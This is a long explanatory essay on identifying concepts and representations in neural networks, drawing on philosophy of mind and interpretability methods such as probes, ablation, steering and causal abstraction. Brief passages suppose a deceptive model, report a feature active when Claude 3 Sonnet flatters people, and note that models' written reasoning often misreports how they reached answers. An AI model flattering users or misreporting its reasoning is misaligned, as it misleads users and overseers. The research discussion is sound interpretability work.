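- Information: *R* carries information about *z*, so *I*(*R*, *z*) is greater than 0.
- Exploitability: *S* can use this information, which means that its behaviour towards *z* can depend on *R* in a way that fits what *R* is supposed to be about.
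- Behaviour: using the information enables *S* to behave robustly in relation to *z*, so that small changes in circumstances don't disrupt the behaviour.
- Role: *R* is part of the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and about the ink the printer had in stock. It represents only the streets for someone who uses it to find their way around, because they don't use the information about the ink. Yetman offers the four conditions as jointly sufficient but doesn't claim they are necessary, so a state that fails one of them might still be a representation.

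The philosopher Jacqueline Harding earlier proposed three criteria for a pattern of activations to represent a property: the pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform a task, and it must be possible in principle for the pattern to misrepresent the property. Yetman leaves out the third. It is usually included because correct representations are thought to explain success and incorrect ones failure. But someone who holds an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost, and someone who only drives on highways can manage with a map that gets only the highways right.

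According to Beckmann and Queloz, Yetman and Williams (2026) both require that a feature play a causal role in producing robust behaviour, and that the system use it in a way that explains its success at a task. However, Yetman's map examples are an argument against tying representation to success. The Golden Gate Bridge feature seems to meet the causal requirement, since forcing it to very high values made the chatbot bring every conversation back to the bridge.

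None of these criteria solves the disjunction problem, because the researcher has to propose a *z* before applying them. The direction in the photograph example carries information about skunks and about skunks-or-striped-cats. If it drives a label that the network reliably applies to both animals, it could meet all four of Yetman's conditions for either content. Its response to a striped cat would then be a mistake if it represents skunks, but correct if it represents skunks-or-striped-cats. Yetman deliberately leaves open what language models represent, including whether they represent the world or only features of text. The conditions are more useful for testing whether a state is a representation at all than for finding its content.

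### A checklist for beliefs

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) comes closest to a checklist. It gives four standards, all matters of degree, for when an internal state of a language model counts as marking a sentence true or false. Beliefs differ from concepts, which are their parts (SKUNK is part of the belief that skunks smell), but beliefs are easier to test because researchers know in advance that the state is supposed to track truth.

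| Standard | What it requires | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The beliefs that a probe reads from the state are mostly true where the model should know the answer | Score the probe on settled facts |
| Coherence | The beliefs roughly obey logic and probability, and rephrasing a sentence doesn't change them | Compare a sentence with its negation, its paraphrases and its combinations with other sentences |
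| Uniformity | The same way of reading the state works for different subjects | Train the probe on one subject and test it on another |
| Use | The model relies on the state as one would rely on a belief | Alter the state and see whether the output gets worse in the expected way |

Researchers can measure accuracy, coherence and uniformity, although they have to decide what score is high enough, but use is harder to measure. If someone pushed a model's state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and the model then recommended taking a newspaper out in the rain, that would be evidence that the model uses the state. But in general, an honest model and a deceptive one would both do better with true beliefs, and they would produce very different text. Without knowing how the model's other states affect its output, researchers can't always predict how changing a belief should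 change that output. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore think there is no comprehensive test of use yet.

Accuracy alone turned out to be weak evidence. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained probes to distinguish true statements from false ones. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, so the probes were detecting something other than truth.

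Researchers can easily add negations to a data set, but they have to use settled facts, and on those facts other properties also coincide with truth. A probe might detect sentences that are true and easy to verify online, or sentences that most Westerners believe. This is a version of the disjunction problem for the concept TRUE. Coherence doesn't solve it, because what most Westerners believe is fairly coherent too. Uniformity would exclude properties that match truth in only one subject, but the early evidence was discouraging. In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found cases in which the direction for truth differed even between positive and negative statements about cities.

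### Measuring error without assuming a content

Zhang and colleagues' error measure for separation is exact, but it can be computed only after someone has chosen what the direction is about. In the 10,000 photographs, the direction makes 65 errors if it is about skunks, 45 if it is about skunks-or-striped-cats, and none if it is about whatever activates it.

Testing for coherence comes closest to avoiding assumptions about what a state is about. No one knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, but a model that assigns high confidence to both must be wrong about one. Similarly, suppose a skunk direction in a language model is active for an English description of an animal and inactive for an exact French translation. If the direction is about animals, one of its responses must be wrong, but if it is about the English word "skunk", both are correct. So researchers can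 test for coherence without knowing what the state is about, but they have to decide which inputs it ought to treat alike.

Researchers could also switch the direction off for one picture at a time and see whether the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, goes down. If it does, the direction was making the network's output worse on that picture. This test doesn't require them to specify the direction's content, but it does assume that the training task sets the standard of correctness, which defenders of deployment functions deny. A drop in loss also wouldn't show that the direction misrepresented the picture, because an accurate state can make the output worse if later layers process it wrongly.

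A third source of evidence is self-correction, which Allen proposed as a sign of concepts in animals. Suppose the direction responds to a blurred picture of a striped cat and becomes inactive as the picture sharpens. This suggests that the direction is about skunks, because if it were about skunks-or-striped-cats there would have been nothing to correct. The inference depends on treating the response to the sharp picture as more accurate. That is reasonable if the content is a kind of animal, but not if it is something like "blurry black-and-white shape".

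Researchers therefore have exact definitions of information and error for a given content, and can define coherence once they have decided which sentences are equivalent. They can also measure how closely two structures correspond and the effects of altering a state. But they have no exact procedure for determining content from a network, its history and its uses.

The right content may not be among the candidates, because networks may divide up the world in ways that don't match any human concept. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest this in their later post, on the grounds that networks' training is so unlike human learning. Even when the candidates are familiar, the choice between them depends on the theory of content. Suppose a skunk direction responds to a black cat with a white stripe painted on it. If the direction's content is whatever activates it, the response is correct. If the content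 depends on the direction's function in training, we need to know whether the training favoured skunks over other striped animals. If it depends on deployment, we need to know what the network is for.

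## Intentional structure as a way of thinking of something

Even if researchers could establish that a direction in a language model is about the planet Venus, they still wouldn't know how it presents Venus. The ancient Greeks used the name Hesperus for a bright point in the evening sky and Phosphorus for one in the morning sky. Both points are Venus, but someone who doesn't know this can believe that Hesperus is a planet while doubting that Phosphorus is one.

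The philosopher Gottlob Frege concluded from such cases that a thought involves a way of thinking of its object as well as the object itself. The cases also suggest a test by which two concepts differ if a rational person could accept a thought that contains one while doubting an otherwise identical thought that contains the other. By this test, HESPERUS differs from PHOSPHORUS, CREATURE WITH A HEART from CREATURE WITH A KIDNEY, and TRIANGULAR (having three angles) from TRILATERAL (having three sides). Someone who has counted a figure's sides might still wonder how many angles it has.

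### Intensional with an s, intentional with a t

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against confusing "intentional", which describes the mind's directedness on things, with "intensional", which means "not extensional" and describes words and sentences. A sentence is extensional if replacing one of its terms with another that has the same extension never changes whether it is true. "Hesperus is a planet" is extensional, because it stays true if we write "Phosphorus" instead. "Anna believes that Hesperus is a planet" is intensional, because the same swap might make it false. Christmas (1998) explains in *Intensionality* that the truth of such a sentence depends on how it refers to things as well as which things it refers to.

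"Intentional" and "intensional" are easy to mix up because many reports of intentional states are intensional sentences. But a sentence can be intensional without being about anyone's mind. "Necessarily, every creature with a heart has a heart" is true, but it becomes false if we replace the last word with "kidney". Conversely, "Anna sees Hesperus" reports an intentional state but is arguably extensional, since anyone who sees Hesperus also sees Phosphorus.

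Every possible triangular figure is trilateral and vice versa, so even adding "necessarily" doesn't distinguish TRIANGULAR from TRILATERAL. Philosophers call a distinction between necessarily equivalent contents hyperintensional (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Hyperintensionality*, 2021).

### Situations in which two properties come apart

If an intension is a function from possible situations to extensions, then to find out whether a network has the concept CREATURE WITH A HEART or CREATURE WITH A KIDNEY, researchers need an input that describes a creature with only one of these organs.

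Suppose researchers test whether a network can label animals by whether they have a heart, using descriptions of 1,000 animals, some of them invented. In 990 descriptions the animal has both a heart and kidneys or neither, and in the other ten it has only one. A network that perfectly tracks kidneys instead would get all 990 right and all ten wrong, scoring 99 per cent. A network that tracks hearts but makes random mistakes on 1 per cent of inputs would score about the same, but it would probably get nine or ten of the ten right. Researchers therefore can't distinguish these networks by their overall scores. A random sample of 100 descriptions would include only one of the ten on average, so researchers have to look for such cases or make them up.

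In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben mentions a network that distinguished huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. He explains why training doesn't rule out such shortcuts. Training pushes a network towards the best possible predictor, but "best" is defined only for inputs that have some chance of occurring. If huskies never appear in snow, a network that tracks the animal and a network that tracks the snow can be equally good predictors. Which one training produces then depends on factors such as the network's design and starting values.

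*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses a similar definition for image networks. It treats a concept as a function *c*(*x*) that gives the probability that the concept applies to any image *x*. A neuron's activation is also a function of the image, *f*(*x*), so researchers can measure how similar *f* and *c* are, for example by accuracy or correlation. This *c* resembles an intension, with images in place of situations. In practice, though, researchers calculate the similarity on a sample of images, so two concepts that agree on every image in the sample will match any given neuron equally well.

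No image could distinguish TRIANGULAR from TRILATERAL, because a closed figure with straight sides that don't cross has as many angles as sides. The two functions therefore return the same set in every possible situation. *Hyperintensionality*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, describes the view, held by some philosophers, that properties which necessarily apply to the same things are one property, and distinguishes it from a parallel view about language. Someone could accept the view about properties and still hold that TRIANGULAR and TRILATERAL are two concepts of a single property.

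It is less clear whether HESPERUS and PHOSPHORUS have the same intension. Philosophers generally think that a name refers to the same thing in every possible situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Logic* notes that this makes "Cicero is Tully" a necessary truth, which leaves the puzzle of how anyone could fail to know it. If HESPERUS works like a name, it has the same intension as PHOSPHORUS. If it works like the description "the brightest point in the evening sky", the intensions differ, because in some possible situations that point is Jupiter. We therefore need to know how someone thinks of Venus before we can specify the intension, so we can't use the intension to find out.

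### Pairing objects with attributes

Formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics, defines a concept by its instances and their attributes together. It starts from a table that records which objects have which attributes:

| | Three sides | Three angles | Equal sides | A right angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilateral triangle | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 3-4-5 triangle | yes | yes | no | yes |
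| Square | no | no | yes | yes |
| 2-by-1 rectangle | no | no | no | yes |

For any set of objects *A*, let *A*′ be the set of attributes they all share. For any set of attributes *B*, let *B*′ be the set of objects that have every attribute in *B*. A formal concept is a pair (*A*, *B*) such that *A*′ = *B* and *B*′ = *A*. *A* is the concept's extent, and *B* is its intent.

Only the equilateral triangle and the square have equal sides, and they share no other attribute in the table. So {equilateral triangle, square} and {equal sides} form a formal concept. The rectangle alone isn't the extent of any formal concept, because its only attribute here is a right angle, which the square and the 3-4-5 triangle also have. The table gives eight formal concepts, including one that applies to every object and one that applies to none.

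Formal concepts form a lattice, which means any two have a meet and a join. The meet is the most general concept that falls under both, and the join is the most specific concept that covers both. For example, the meet of "equal sides" and "a right angle" is the concept whose only instance is the square.

This method can't distinguish TRIANGULAR from TRILATERAL either. The two three-sided objects in the table share only the attributes of having three sides and having three angles, so no formal concept can include one attribute in its intent without the other. Adding more figures wouldn't change this. If a table lists only actual creatures, the method also can't distinguish having a heart from having a kidney, though adding one imaginary creature with a heart and no kidney would be enough. So formal concept analysis gives more information about what a concept's instances have in common, but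 it doesn't draw finer distinctions than functions from possible situations do.

Researchers have looked for concept lattices in neural networks. *Formalising Concepts as Grounded Abstractions* (2021) sets out a lattice of concepts over representations that a network learns without labels. Xiong and Staab (2025), in *From Tokens to Lattices*, argue that a language model trained to fill in missing words implicitly learns a table of objects and attributes. They rebuild a lattice from this table without starting from human concepts, so the lattice can contain concepts people have never defined.

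*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) tested the idea on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The objects were animals, plants, foods, events and kinds of cognition from WordNet, a database of English words. GPT-4o chose the attributes, such as "can fly", and marked which objects had each one. Xiong then found a direction in each model's activations for every attribute, and counted an object as having the attribute if its activations passed a threshold along that direction. A concept with several attributes corresponds to the region where the activations pass all of their thresholds.

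The average F1 score for recovering the table was 78 to 83 per cent for animals, plants and foods, and 70 to 75 per cent for events and cognition. A random baseline scored 45 to 50 per cent. These scores measure agreement with another language model, GPT-4o, which supplied the answers. When Xiong used the directions to work out which concepts fall under which others, and compared the results with WordNet, the scores ranged from 57 to 77 per cent.

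The examples of meets are less convincing. A meet of HORSE and ZEBRA would apply only to animals that are both, but the top results included "pony" and "stallion", and no pony is a zebra. The method seems to have found words close to HORSE instead.

Xiong presents the lattice as a way to capture the intensions of concepts as well as their extensions, but the method calculates an attribute's direction entirely from the objects that have it and the objects that don't. "Three sides" and "three angles" divide the objects in the same way, so they would get the same direction even if the model processed the two phrases differently.

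The rows of the table could instead be inputs to the network. Zhang and colleagues do something like this when they pair sets of data points with sets of autoencoder features, which allows at most 2^*d* formal concepts for *d* features. If the data points are pieces of text, the table can distinguish TRIANGULAR from TRILATERAL, because the two words appear in different texts. But it can also distinguish CHEESE from FROMAGE, although English and French speakers presumably think of cheese in much the same way, so it would be separating words rather than ways of thinking.

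### Inferential role and holism

Inferential-role theories distinguish concepts by the inferences they permit. Someone who has TRILATERAL may infer directly from "this figure is trilateral" that it has three sides, but needs some geometry to conclude that it has three angles. The reverse holds for TRIANGULAR. We can write the role of a concept *C* as the set of pairs (*p*, *q*) in which *p* or *q* contains *C* and the thinker may infer *q* from *p* in one step. TRIANGULAR and TRILATERAL then have different roles, so this proposal distinguishes them, while possible situations and formal concept analysis do not.

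The distinction between thinking of a figure as triangular and thinking of it as trilateral depends on the words "in one step". If we counted every inference that can never lead from truth to falsehood, the difference would disappear, because whatever follows from a figure's being triangular also follows from its being trilateral. In a formal proof system, the rules determine what a step is, but people and networks have no such list of rules. A researcher could compare the answers a language model gives immediately with those it reaches only after writing out its reasoning. This would be at best a rough guide to which inferences take one step, because a model can also go through intermediate steps in its layers without writing anything.

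In *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?*, Räz (2022) finds some evidence that networks can represent non-trivial inferential relations between concepts, but thinks our ability to identify the concepts themselves is severely limited.

The best-known problem for these theories is holism. If every inference helps determine which concept a person has, people with different beliefs about skunks don't share the concept SKUNK, so they can't disagree about skunks.

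Holism would also make it hard to describe how a network changes. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, discusses an experiment in which researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. We would naturally say that the model now has a different belief about the Eiffel Tower. But if every inference helps determine which concept the model has, the researchers have replaced its concept of the Eiffel Tower, and the old and new beliefs share no concept.

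One response is to count only a few inferences. This works well for AND, where Peacocke needed just three, but it is hard to say which inferences belong to SKUNK. "Skunks are animals" might be part of the concept or just something everyone knows about skunks, and Quine argued there is no principled way to draw this line.

Another response is to ask only that two people's concepts have similar roles. Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that we can't compare two roles without first matching up their parts. To say that your SKUNK and mine both lead to SMELLY, we have to assume that we share SMELLY. If our SMELLY concepts are also only similar, we have to match up the parts of their roles too.

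### Boge's case for proxies instead of concepts

The philosopher Florian Boge thinks that neural networks probably lack the links between concepts that would justify saying they have concepts at all. In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, Boge (2024) starts from an undemanding account of concepts so as not to exclude networks by definition. On this account, a concept is a fairly stable but revisable representation with at least minimal meaning, and we attribute it to a creature because it explains what the creature can do.

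Boge draws on research about Alex, a parrot that could say whether objects it had never seen before were the same or different in colour or shape. Albert Newen and Andreas Bartels took this to show that a creature needs a small net of concepts to have even one. To have the concept RED, it needs a concept of another colour and at least two concepts of another sort, such as ROUND and SQUARE. It must be able to combine each of those two with colour concepts but not with each other.

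A proxy stands in for something else in some contexts but not all, like a person who votes on a colleague's behalf at one meeting. Boge calls a structure in a network a functional concept proxy, relative to a set of tasks *T*, if it plays the same causal roles as a concept in every task in *T* but fails to do so in at least one task outside *T*.

Boge's main example is a network that generates pictures. In 2018, David Bau and colleagues identified units that were active when it drew trees. As they switched off more of these units, fewer trees appeared in its pictures, so for this task the units did what a concept of trees would do. They also found units that produced vertical bars or greyish-violet smudges, and the pictures improved when they switched those off. Boge argues that a person would never come to think of smudges as typical of bedrooms, as beds are. If smudges and beds are equally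 meaningful to the network, he doubts that anything is meaningful to it. He finds it more plausible that the network has merely learned which patterns of pixels occur together.

Boge finds further support in adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. In a famous case, a network correctly classified a picture of a panda, then classified it as a gibbon with even greater confidence after researchers added noise too faint for people to see.

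Those who think networks have concepts could reply that the network has concepts, but not ours. Freiesleben thinks networks probably learn some human concepts and some non-human ones. Boge considers this reply far-fetched. If a police officer failed to recognise a wanted man who had put on a little make-up, we wouldn't explain the failure by saying the officer had alien concepts.

Other critics question whether adversarial examples are a fair test. Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone found that people can often predict which wrong label a network will give, which suggests its mistakes aren't so alien. Cameron Buckner added that a network is usually limited to a fixed list of labels and can't give a more qualified answer. Boge replies that these experiments cover only the adversarial examples that happen to fit human perception.

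The smudges also seem to be weaker evidence than Boge suggests. A painter whose brush leaves smudges doesn't necessarily have a defective concept of a bed. Similarly, the units that produce smudges may be part of how the network draws rather than what it represents about bedrooms.

Boge's definition also faces a more general difficulty. Putnam's concept ELM served him as well as an expert's would in most conversations, but he couldn't use it to tell elms from beeches. We don't usually conclude that he had only a proxy. Boge can reply that it matters why a structure fails, and that failures count when they reveal missing links to other concepts or links to things without meaning. But then he needs to say how many links can be missing, and holism makes that question hard to answer.

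Boge allows that attributing concepts to networks may become easier to defend when they handle several kinds of input, and he doesn't claim to have settled the matter. Most of his examples are networks built for one task. A current chatbot can describe a bed, recognise one in a photograph and explain what it is for, so it has many of the links that the picture generator lacked, though others may still be missing. Shea, in *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, discusses Sarah Fisher's point that language models seem to lack sensorimotor representations and many of the special-purpose systems that people use to simulate situations.

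A proxy can also outperform any human concept. Boge describes SciNet, a network that researchers trained to predict the motion of a pendulum. Two of the three units in its narrowest layer came to match the two constants in the physicists' equation, and the third was barely active. The researchers could recognise the constants because they already knew the equation. Boge worries that in less familiar areas, networks will succeed by using proxies that match no scientist's concept.

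### Concepts from definitions

*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence about links between concepts in language models on a much larger scale. The study used a reverse dictionary task, in which the model reads a description and has to supply the word, such as "moon" for "Earth's natural satellite". Each prompt contained some worked examples, then a new description followed by an arrow. The researchers recorded the model's answer and took its activations at the arrow, in the second-to-last layer, as its representation of the concept.

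The researchers used 1,854 everyday objects and reserved a fifth of them for the worked examples. Their main model was a version of Llama 3 70B trained only to predict text. It gave the exact word, or a listed synonym, about 80 per cent of the time after one example and 89 per cent after 24. Definitions like these may well have been in its training data, but the results were similar with newly written descriptions.

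In another test, the researchers gave the model an example that paired the description they were about to ask about with a wrong answer, such as a random string of letters. When this was the only example, the model copied the wrong answer. As they added correct examples for other concepts, it gave the right word more often.

Xu and colleagues calculated the similarity between the representations of every pair of concepts, then checked how much the pattern of similarities changed with the prompt. The pattern from prompts with one example correlated at 0.80 with the pattern from prompts with 120 examples, rising to 0.97 for prompts with 24 examples. Across dozens of other models, those whose patterns were closer to Llama's also tended to do better on tests of language understanding and reasoning, with a correlation of 0.83.

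The researchers also used the representations to predict human judgements and compared these representations with those from FastText, an older method that gives each word a fixed list of numbers.

| Human judgement | Llama 3 70B | FastText |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of 999 pairs of words (correlation) | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Odd one out of three objects (accuracy) | 52% | 43% |
| Category an object belongs to (accuracy) | 91% | 78% |

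Guessing would score 33 per cent on the odd-one-out task, and because people disagree with one another, no method can score above about 68 per cent. The model did worst when people had chosen by colour or texture, which may be hard to learn from text. It did well at rating particular properties, such as the speed or size of animals, with a median correlation with human ratings of 0.82 across 52 combinations of category and property.

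Xu and colleagues connect their results to the theory that a concept's meaning depends on its relations to other concepts and its role in thinking. The stable pattern is good evidence for the relations but weaker evidence for the role. Similarity is the same in both directions, but inference often isn't. If something is a skunk, we can infer that it's an animal, but not the reverse. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that models may not use these representations when they produce ordinary text. Comparing patterns of similarity also doesn't answer Fodor and Lepore's objection, because the researchers matched concepts across models by giving every model the same descriptions.

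The reverse dictionary is also a poor test of ways of thinking, because it is designed to treat different descriptions of the same thing as equivalent. "A round, glowing object that hangs in the night sky" and "Earth's natural satellite" present the moon differently, but both count as descriptions of MOON. To test for ways of thinking, researchers could give a model one description of Venus as it appears in the evening and another as it appears in the morning. They could then check whether the two representations lead to different conclusions, and whether this changes after the model reads that both descriptions fit the same planet.

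### Logging what a system thinks

The philosopher David Chalmers thinks that researchers should try to learn what a system believes and wants, not just which concepts it is using. Beliefs and desires are propositional attitudes, or attitudes to propositions such as *it is hot outside*. Chalmers proposes a thought logger, a program that would take a full description of an AI system's computations, and perhaps of its environment, and list the system's propositional attitudes over time. For a chess program, the log might include the goal of winning and 80 per cent confidence that a certain queen move will achieve it. To avoid the question of whether AI systems have minds, he uses a broad notion of propositional attitude on which even a thermostat can have a goal.

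A list of active concepts would not be enough to identify a system's thoughts. If KILL and HUMANS are both active, the system might be representing either *kill humans* or *don't kill humans*. Even if the logger identified the right proposition, it would still have to determine whether the system believed it, wanted it to be true or was merely supposing it. Chalmers also points out that a feature may not correspond to a concept at all. Researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active when the model flatters people, but someone can flatter people without having the concept of flattery.

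Chalmers takes as standard the view that propositions are structures built from concepts. A thought logger therefore needs concepts that stay the same across propositions, and it has to work out which concepts go together. Chalmers discusses a 2024 method by Jiahai Feng and colleagues that does this in a very simple setting. One probe finds people's names in a model's activations, another finds countries, and a third matches names to countries, which produces a list of propositions, such as that Greg lives in Italy. The method works only for kinds of proposition that the researchers have chosen in advance. Sparse autoencoders can find unexpected concepts but don't show how they combine. Asking a model to write down its reasoning gives whole propositions, but they are often an inaccurate account of how it reached its answer. Chalmers expects a good thought logger to take decades to develop.

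The logger would also need to identify concepts finely enough. If a log specified each proposition by the possible situations in which it is true, "2 + 2 = 4" would have the same entry as any difficult theorem in mathematics, because both are true in every possible situation. Chalmers's sample log avoids this problem by using sentences, but someone still has to choose the words. Suppose a system that controls a telescope has the goal of photographing Venus. If it thinks of Venus only as Hesperus, it will point the telescope at the evening sky, and if it thinks of Venus only as Phosphorus, it will wait until morning. The entry "Goal: photograph Venus" would be true in both cases, but no one could use it to predict when the system will take the picture.

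## Causal structure as the role a concept plays in the network

One of Fodor's conditions on a theory of concepts is that concepts are causes and effects of other mental events. For example, a system that thinks of Venus as Hesperus will point its telescope at the evening sky only if that representation affects how it controls the telescope. For a state inside a network, this means that changing the input in the relevant way must change the state, and changing the state while holding the input fixed must change later states or the output.

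The second part is about what would happen under an intervention. According to *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), a system has a particular causal structure if certain counterfactual statements about interventions are true of it. One such statement might be "if this skunk state had been a badger state, the network would have written 'badger'". Researchers can check such statements directly because they can change any activation and rerun the network on the same input, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain.

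### Information that a network doesn't use

A probe can read information from a state that has no effect on anything. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model that makes English verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". An extra neuron is added that takes the value −1 when the subject is masculine and +1 when it is feminine, but has no outgoing connections. The new model behaves exactly like the old one on every input, yet a probe could read the subject's gender perfectly from the extra neuron.

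Real models contain information they have finished using. In most language models, each layer adds its results to a running total that later layers receive, so information from an early layer can stay readable long afterwards. For this reason, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, prefer to study the layer where a probe's score rises most steeply rather than the layer where the probe is most accurate. They reason that the model is probably constructing the representation at that layer and not just carrying it forward.

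### Removing a concept

Researchers can test whether a network uses a state by removing the state and seeing what goes wrong. Nam, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation*, did this systematically in a small network that answers questions about 350 animals. The network receives an animal and a kind of question, such as "elephant" and "category", and outputs the properties that answer it, such as "is an animal". One group of units encodes the kind of question. The researchers set different combinations of these units to zero and measured how well the network still answered.

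They then reasoned backwards from success. If the network answers correctly after a random removal, how likely is it that a given unit was still in place? Call this probability *p*. The unit's importance is

1 − *H*(*p*), where *H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

If the network can't answer without the unit, *p* is 1 and the importance is 1. If the unit makes no difference, *p* is 0.5 and the importance is 0. A unit that always interferes has a *p* of 0 and an importance of 1. Importance correlated with how active a unit was (0.66), but many very active units had little importance. A researcher who only recorded activations would have counted those units as part of how the network represents the question.

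Testing combinations also reveals backups. Suppose a network can recognise skunks with either of two units, A and B, and fails only if it loses both. Removing either one alone has no effect, so someone who tests one unit at a time will conclude that neither matters. Of the four possible combinations, three leave the network working, and A is in place in two of those three. So *p* is 2/3 and A's importance is about 0.08, which is small but not zero. Backups might also help explain why every network failed the `is_causal` test. Units can also interact in the opposite way, as in a case cited by Nam and colleagues where a second removal reversed the damage from the first.

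The main limitation is the number of combinations. Thirty units have more than a billion, so in larger networks researchers have to estimate importance from a sample of them.

### Amplifying a concept

Researchers can also make a feature more active than it would normally be, which they call steering. In the best-known example, from 2024, researchers at Anthropic amplified the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. According to Beckmann and Queloz, the researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the chatbot what its physical form was. The chatbot, which ordinarily replied that it was an AI and had no physical form, now replied "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and described its orange colour, towers and cables. Anthropic let the public talk to this version for a while under the name Golden Gate Claude.

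The experiment shows that the feature can affect what the chatbot writes, but it is weaker evidence about what the feature normally does, because the feature's activation never reaches ten times its normal maximum unless someone intervenes. The experiment also doesn't show that the feature gives the chatbot access to information about the bridge. The reply could have begun in the same way if the feature only made the words "Golden Gate Bridge" more likely. Any competent language model that had written that it was the bridge would probably go on to mention towers and cables.

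A more informative experiment would be to set the feature to zero and ask the chatbot what the orange bridge in San Francisco is called. If the chatbot could no longer answer but could still name the Brooklyn Bridge, this would be good evidence that it normally uses the feature to think about the Golden Gate Bridge.

### Whether changing one concept disturbs others

The Brooklyn Bridge question matters because an intervention on one concept may also affect others. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured how consistent the effects of a single feature are. They removed features one at a time from a middle layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B and repeated each removal in many contexts. For each context *c* they calculated

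Δ(*c*) = next-word scores without the feature − next-word scores with it

Each Δ(*c*) is a list of numbers, one for every word or word fragment the model could write next. If removing a feature always pushed the output the same way, all its Δs would point in one direction. Such features were rare in all three types of sparse autoencoder tested.

Hoang and colleagues distinguish two roles a feature might have. Value-like features carry stored information, such as which country a city is in. Pointer-like features support an operation, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. The effects of value-like features more often stayed within a few directions, while those of pointer-like features were mostly scattered. The scatter makes sense because the copied word differs from prompt to prompt.

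They also mention earlier findings that the effect of steering can vary from prompt to prompt and can even be the opposite of what was intended. A researcher who has amplified a feature in one conversation therefore can't assume it will have the same effect in the next.

A benchmark called RAVEL tests more directly whether an intervention leaves other information unchanged. It gives a model the sentence "The city of Paris is located in the country of" and replaces some of the model's features with those from the same sentence about Tokyo. The model should now answer "Japan", but it should still give the right language and continent for Paris. Hoang and colleagues used this set-up to find features that carry information about countries. They searched for the smallest sufficient set, but the search still selected between 2,828 and 12,900 of about 65,000 features, depending on the autoencoder.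 If changing the country involves thousands of features, some of them probably also help to represent other things.

The choice of autoencoder also affects how an intervention changes the network. Let *h* be the function that converts a network's activations into concept values, and let *f* be a change to those values, such as doubling SKUNK. Squires and Ravikumar (2026) explain in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* that the resulting change to the activations is *h*⁻¹ ∘ *f* ∘ *h*, which means applying *h*, then *f*, then undoing *h*. Since *h* depends on an autoencoder's random starting values, doubling SKUNK can change the activations differently from one autoencoder to another.

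Even a successful edit may be weak evidence that a feature is a meaningful unit. Hoang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues, who kept parts of their autoencoders at random starting values. These autoencoders worked about as well as fully trained ones for editing a model's behaviour.

### Swapping states between inputs

Removing or amplifying a state can show that it matters, but is less useful for finding out what it contributes. To find that out, researchers can predict exactly how the output should change when they copy the state from a run on one input into a run on another. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) explains the method with a network that adds three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*. The hypothesis is that the network first computes *a* + *b*, stores the result in some state *L*, and then adds *c*.

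To test this, they would run the network on a base input, 1, 2, 3, for which the correct answer is 6, and on a source input, 4, 5, 6, recording the value of *L* from the source run. Then they would run the base input again with *L* set to that value. If *L* holds *a* + *b*, the network should add 4 + 5 from the source to 3 from the base and output 12. Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention.

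An output of 12 doesn't prove the hypothesis. Each number in the source is exactly 3 more than the corresponding number in the base, so a state that held *a* + *c* or *b* + *c* would also lead to 12. The source 4, 7, 9 would separate these possibilities:

| What *L* holds | Output with source 4, 5, 6 | Output with source 4, 7, 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| *a* | 9 | 9 |
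| *b* | 9 | 11 |
| *a* + *b* | 12 | 14 |
| *a* + *c* | 12 | 15 |
| *b* + *c* | 12 | 17 |
| *a* + *b* + *c* | 15 | 20 |

For this reason, the definition requires the prediction to hold for every pair of inputs. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if its variables can be paired with parts of the network so that intervening on a variable always has the same effect as intervening on its part. With single-digit numbers there are 1,000 possible inputs, and so a million pairs of base and source. Researchers usually test a sample and report the interchange intervention accuracy:

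accuracy = pairs for which the network and the algorithm give the same output after the swap / pairs tested

Geiger and colleagues tried the method on two networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences contained difficult combinations of words such as "every", "no" and "not". One network, based on BERT, got 88 per cent of the hardest test right, while an older type of network got 46 per cent. The researchers compared both with an algorithm that works out the relation between matching phrases and then combines the results. Using swaps, they found that the BERT network partly followed the algorithm's structure, but they found no such structure in the other network. The method can help explain why one network succeeds where another fails.

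In these experiments, each variable corresponded to a set of neurons. Since networks rarely store things in separate neurons, *Causal Abstraction* (2023), the standard paper on the theory, also covers swaps of distributed states, which it calls distributed interchange interventions. Researchers apply a reversible function *φ*, called an alignment map, to the activations, swap some of the resulting numbers between the two inputs, and apply *φ*⁻¹ to return to ordinary activations. In the most common version, *φ* is a rotation, and a training procedure searches for the rotation that gives the highest accuracy.

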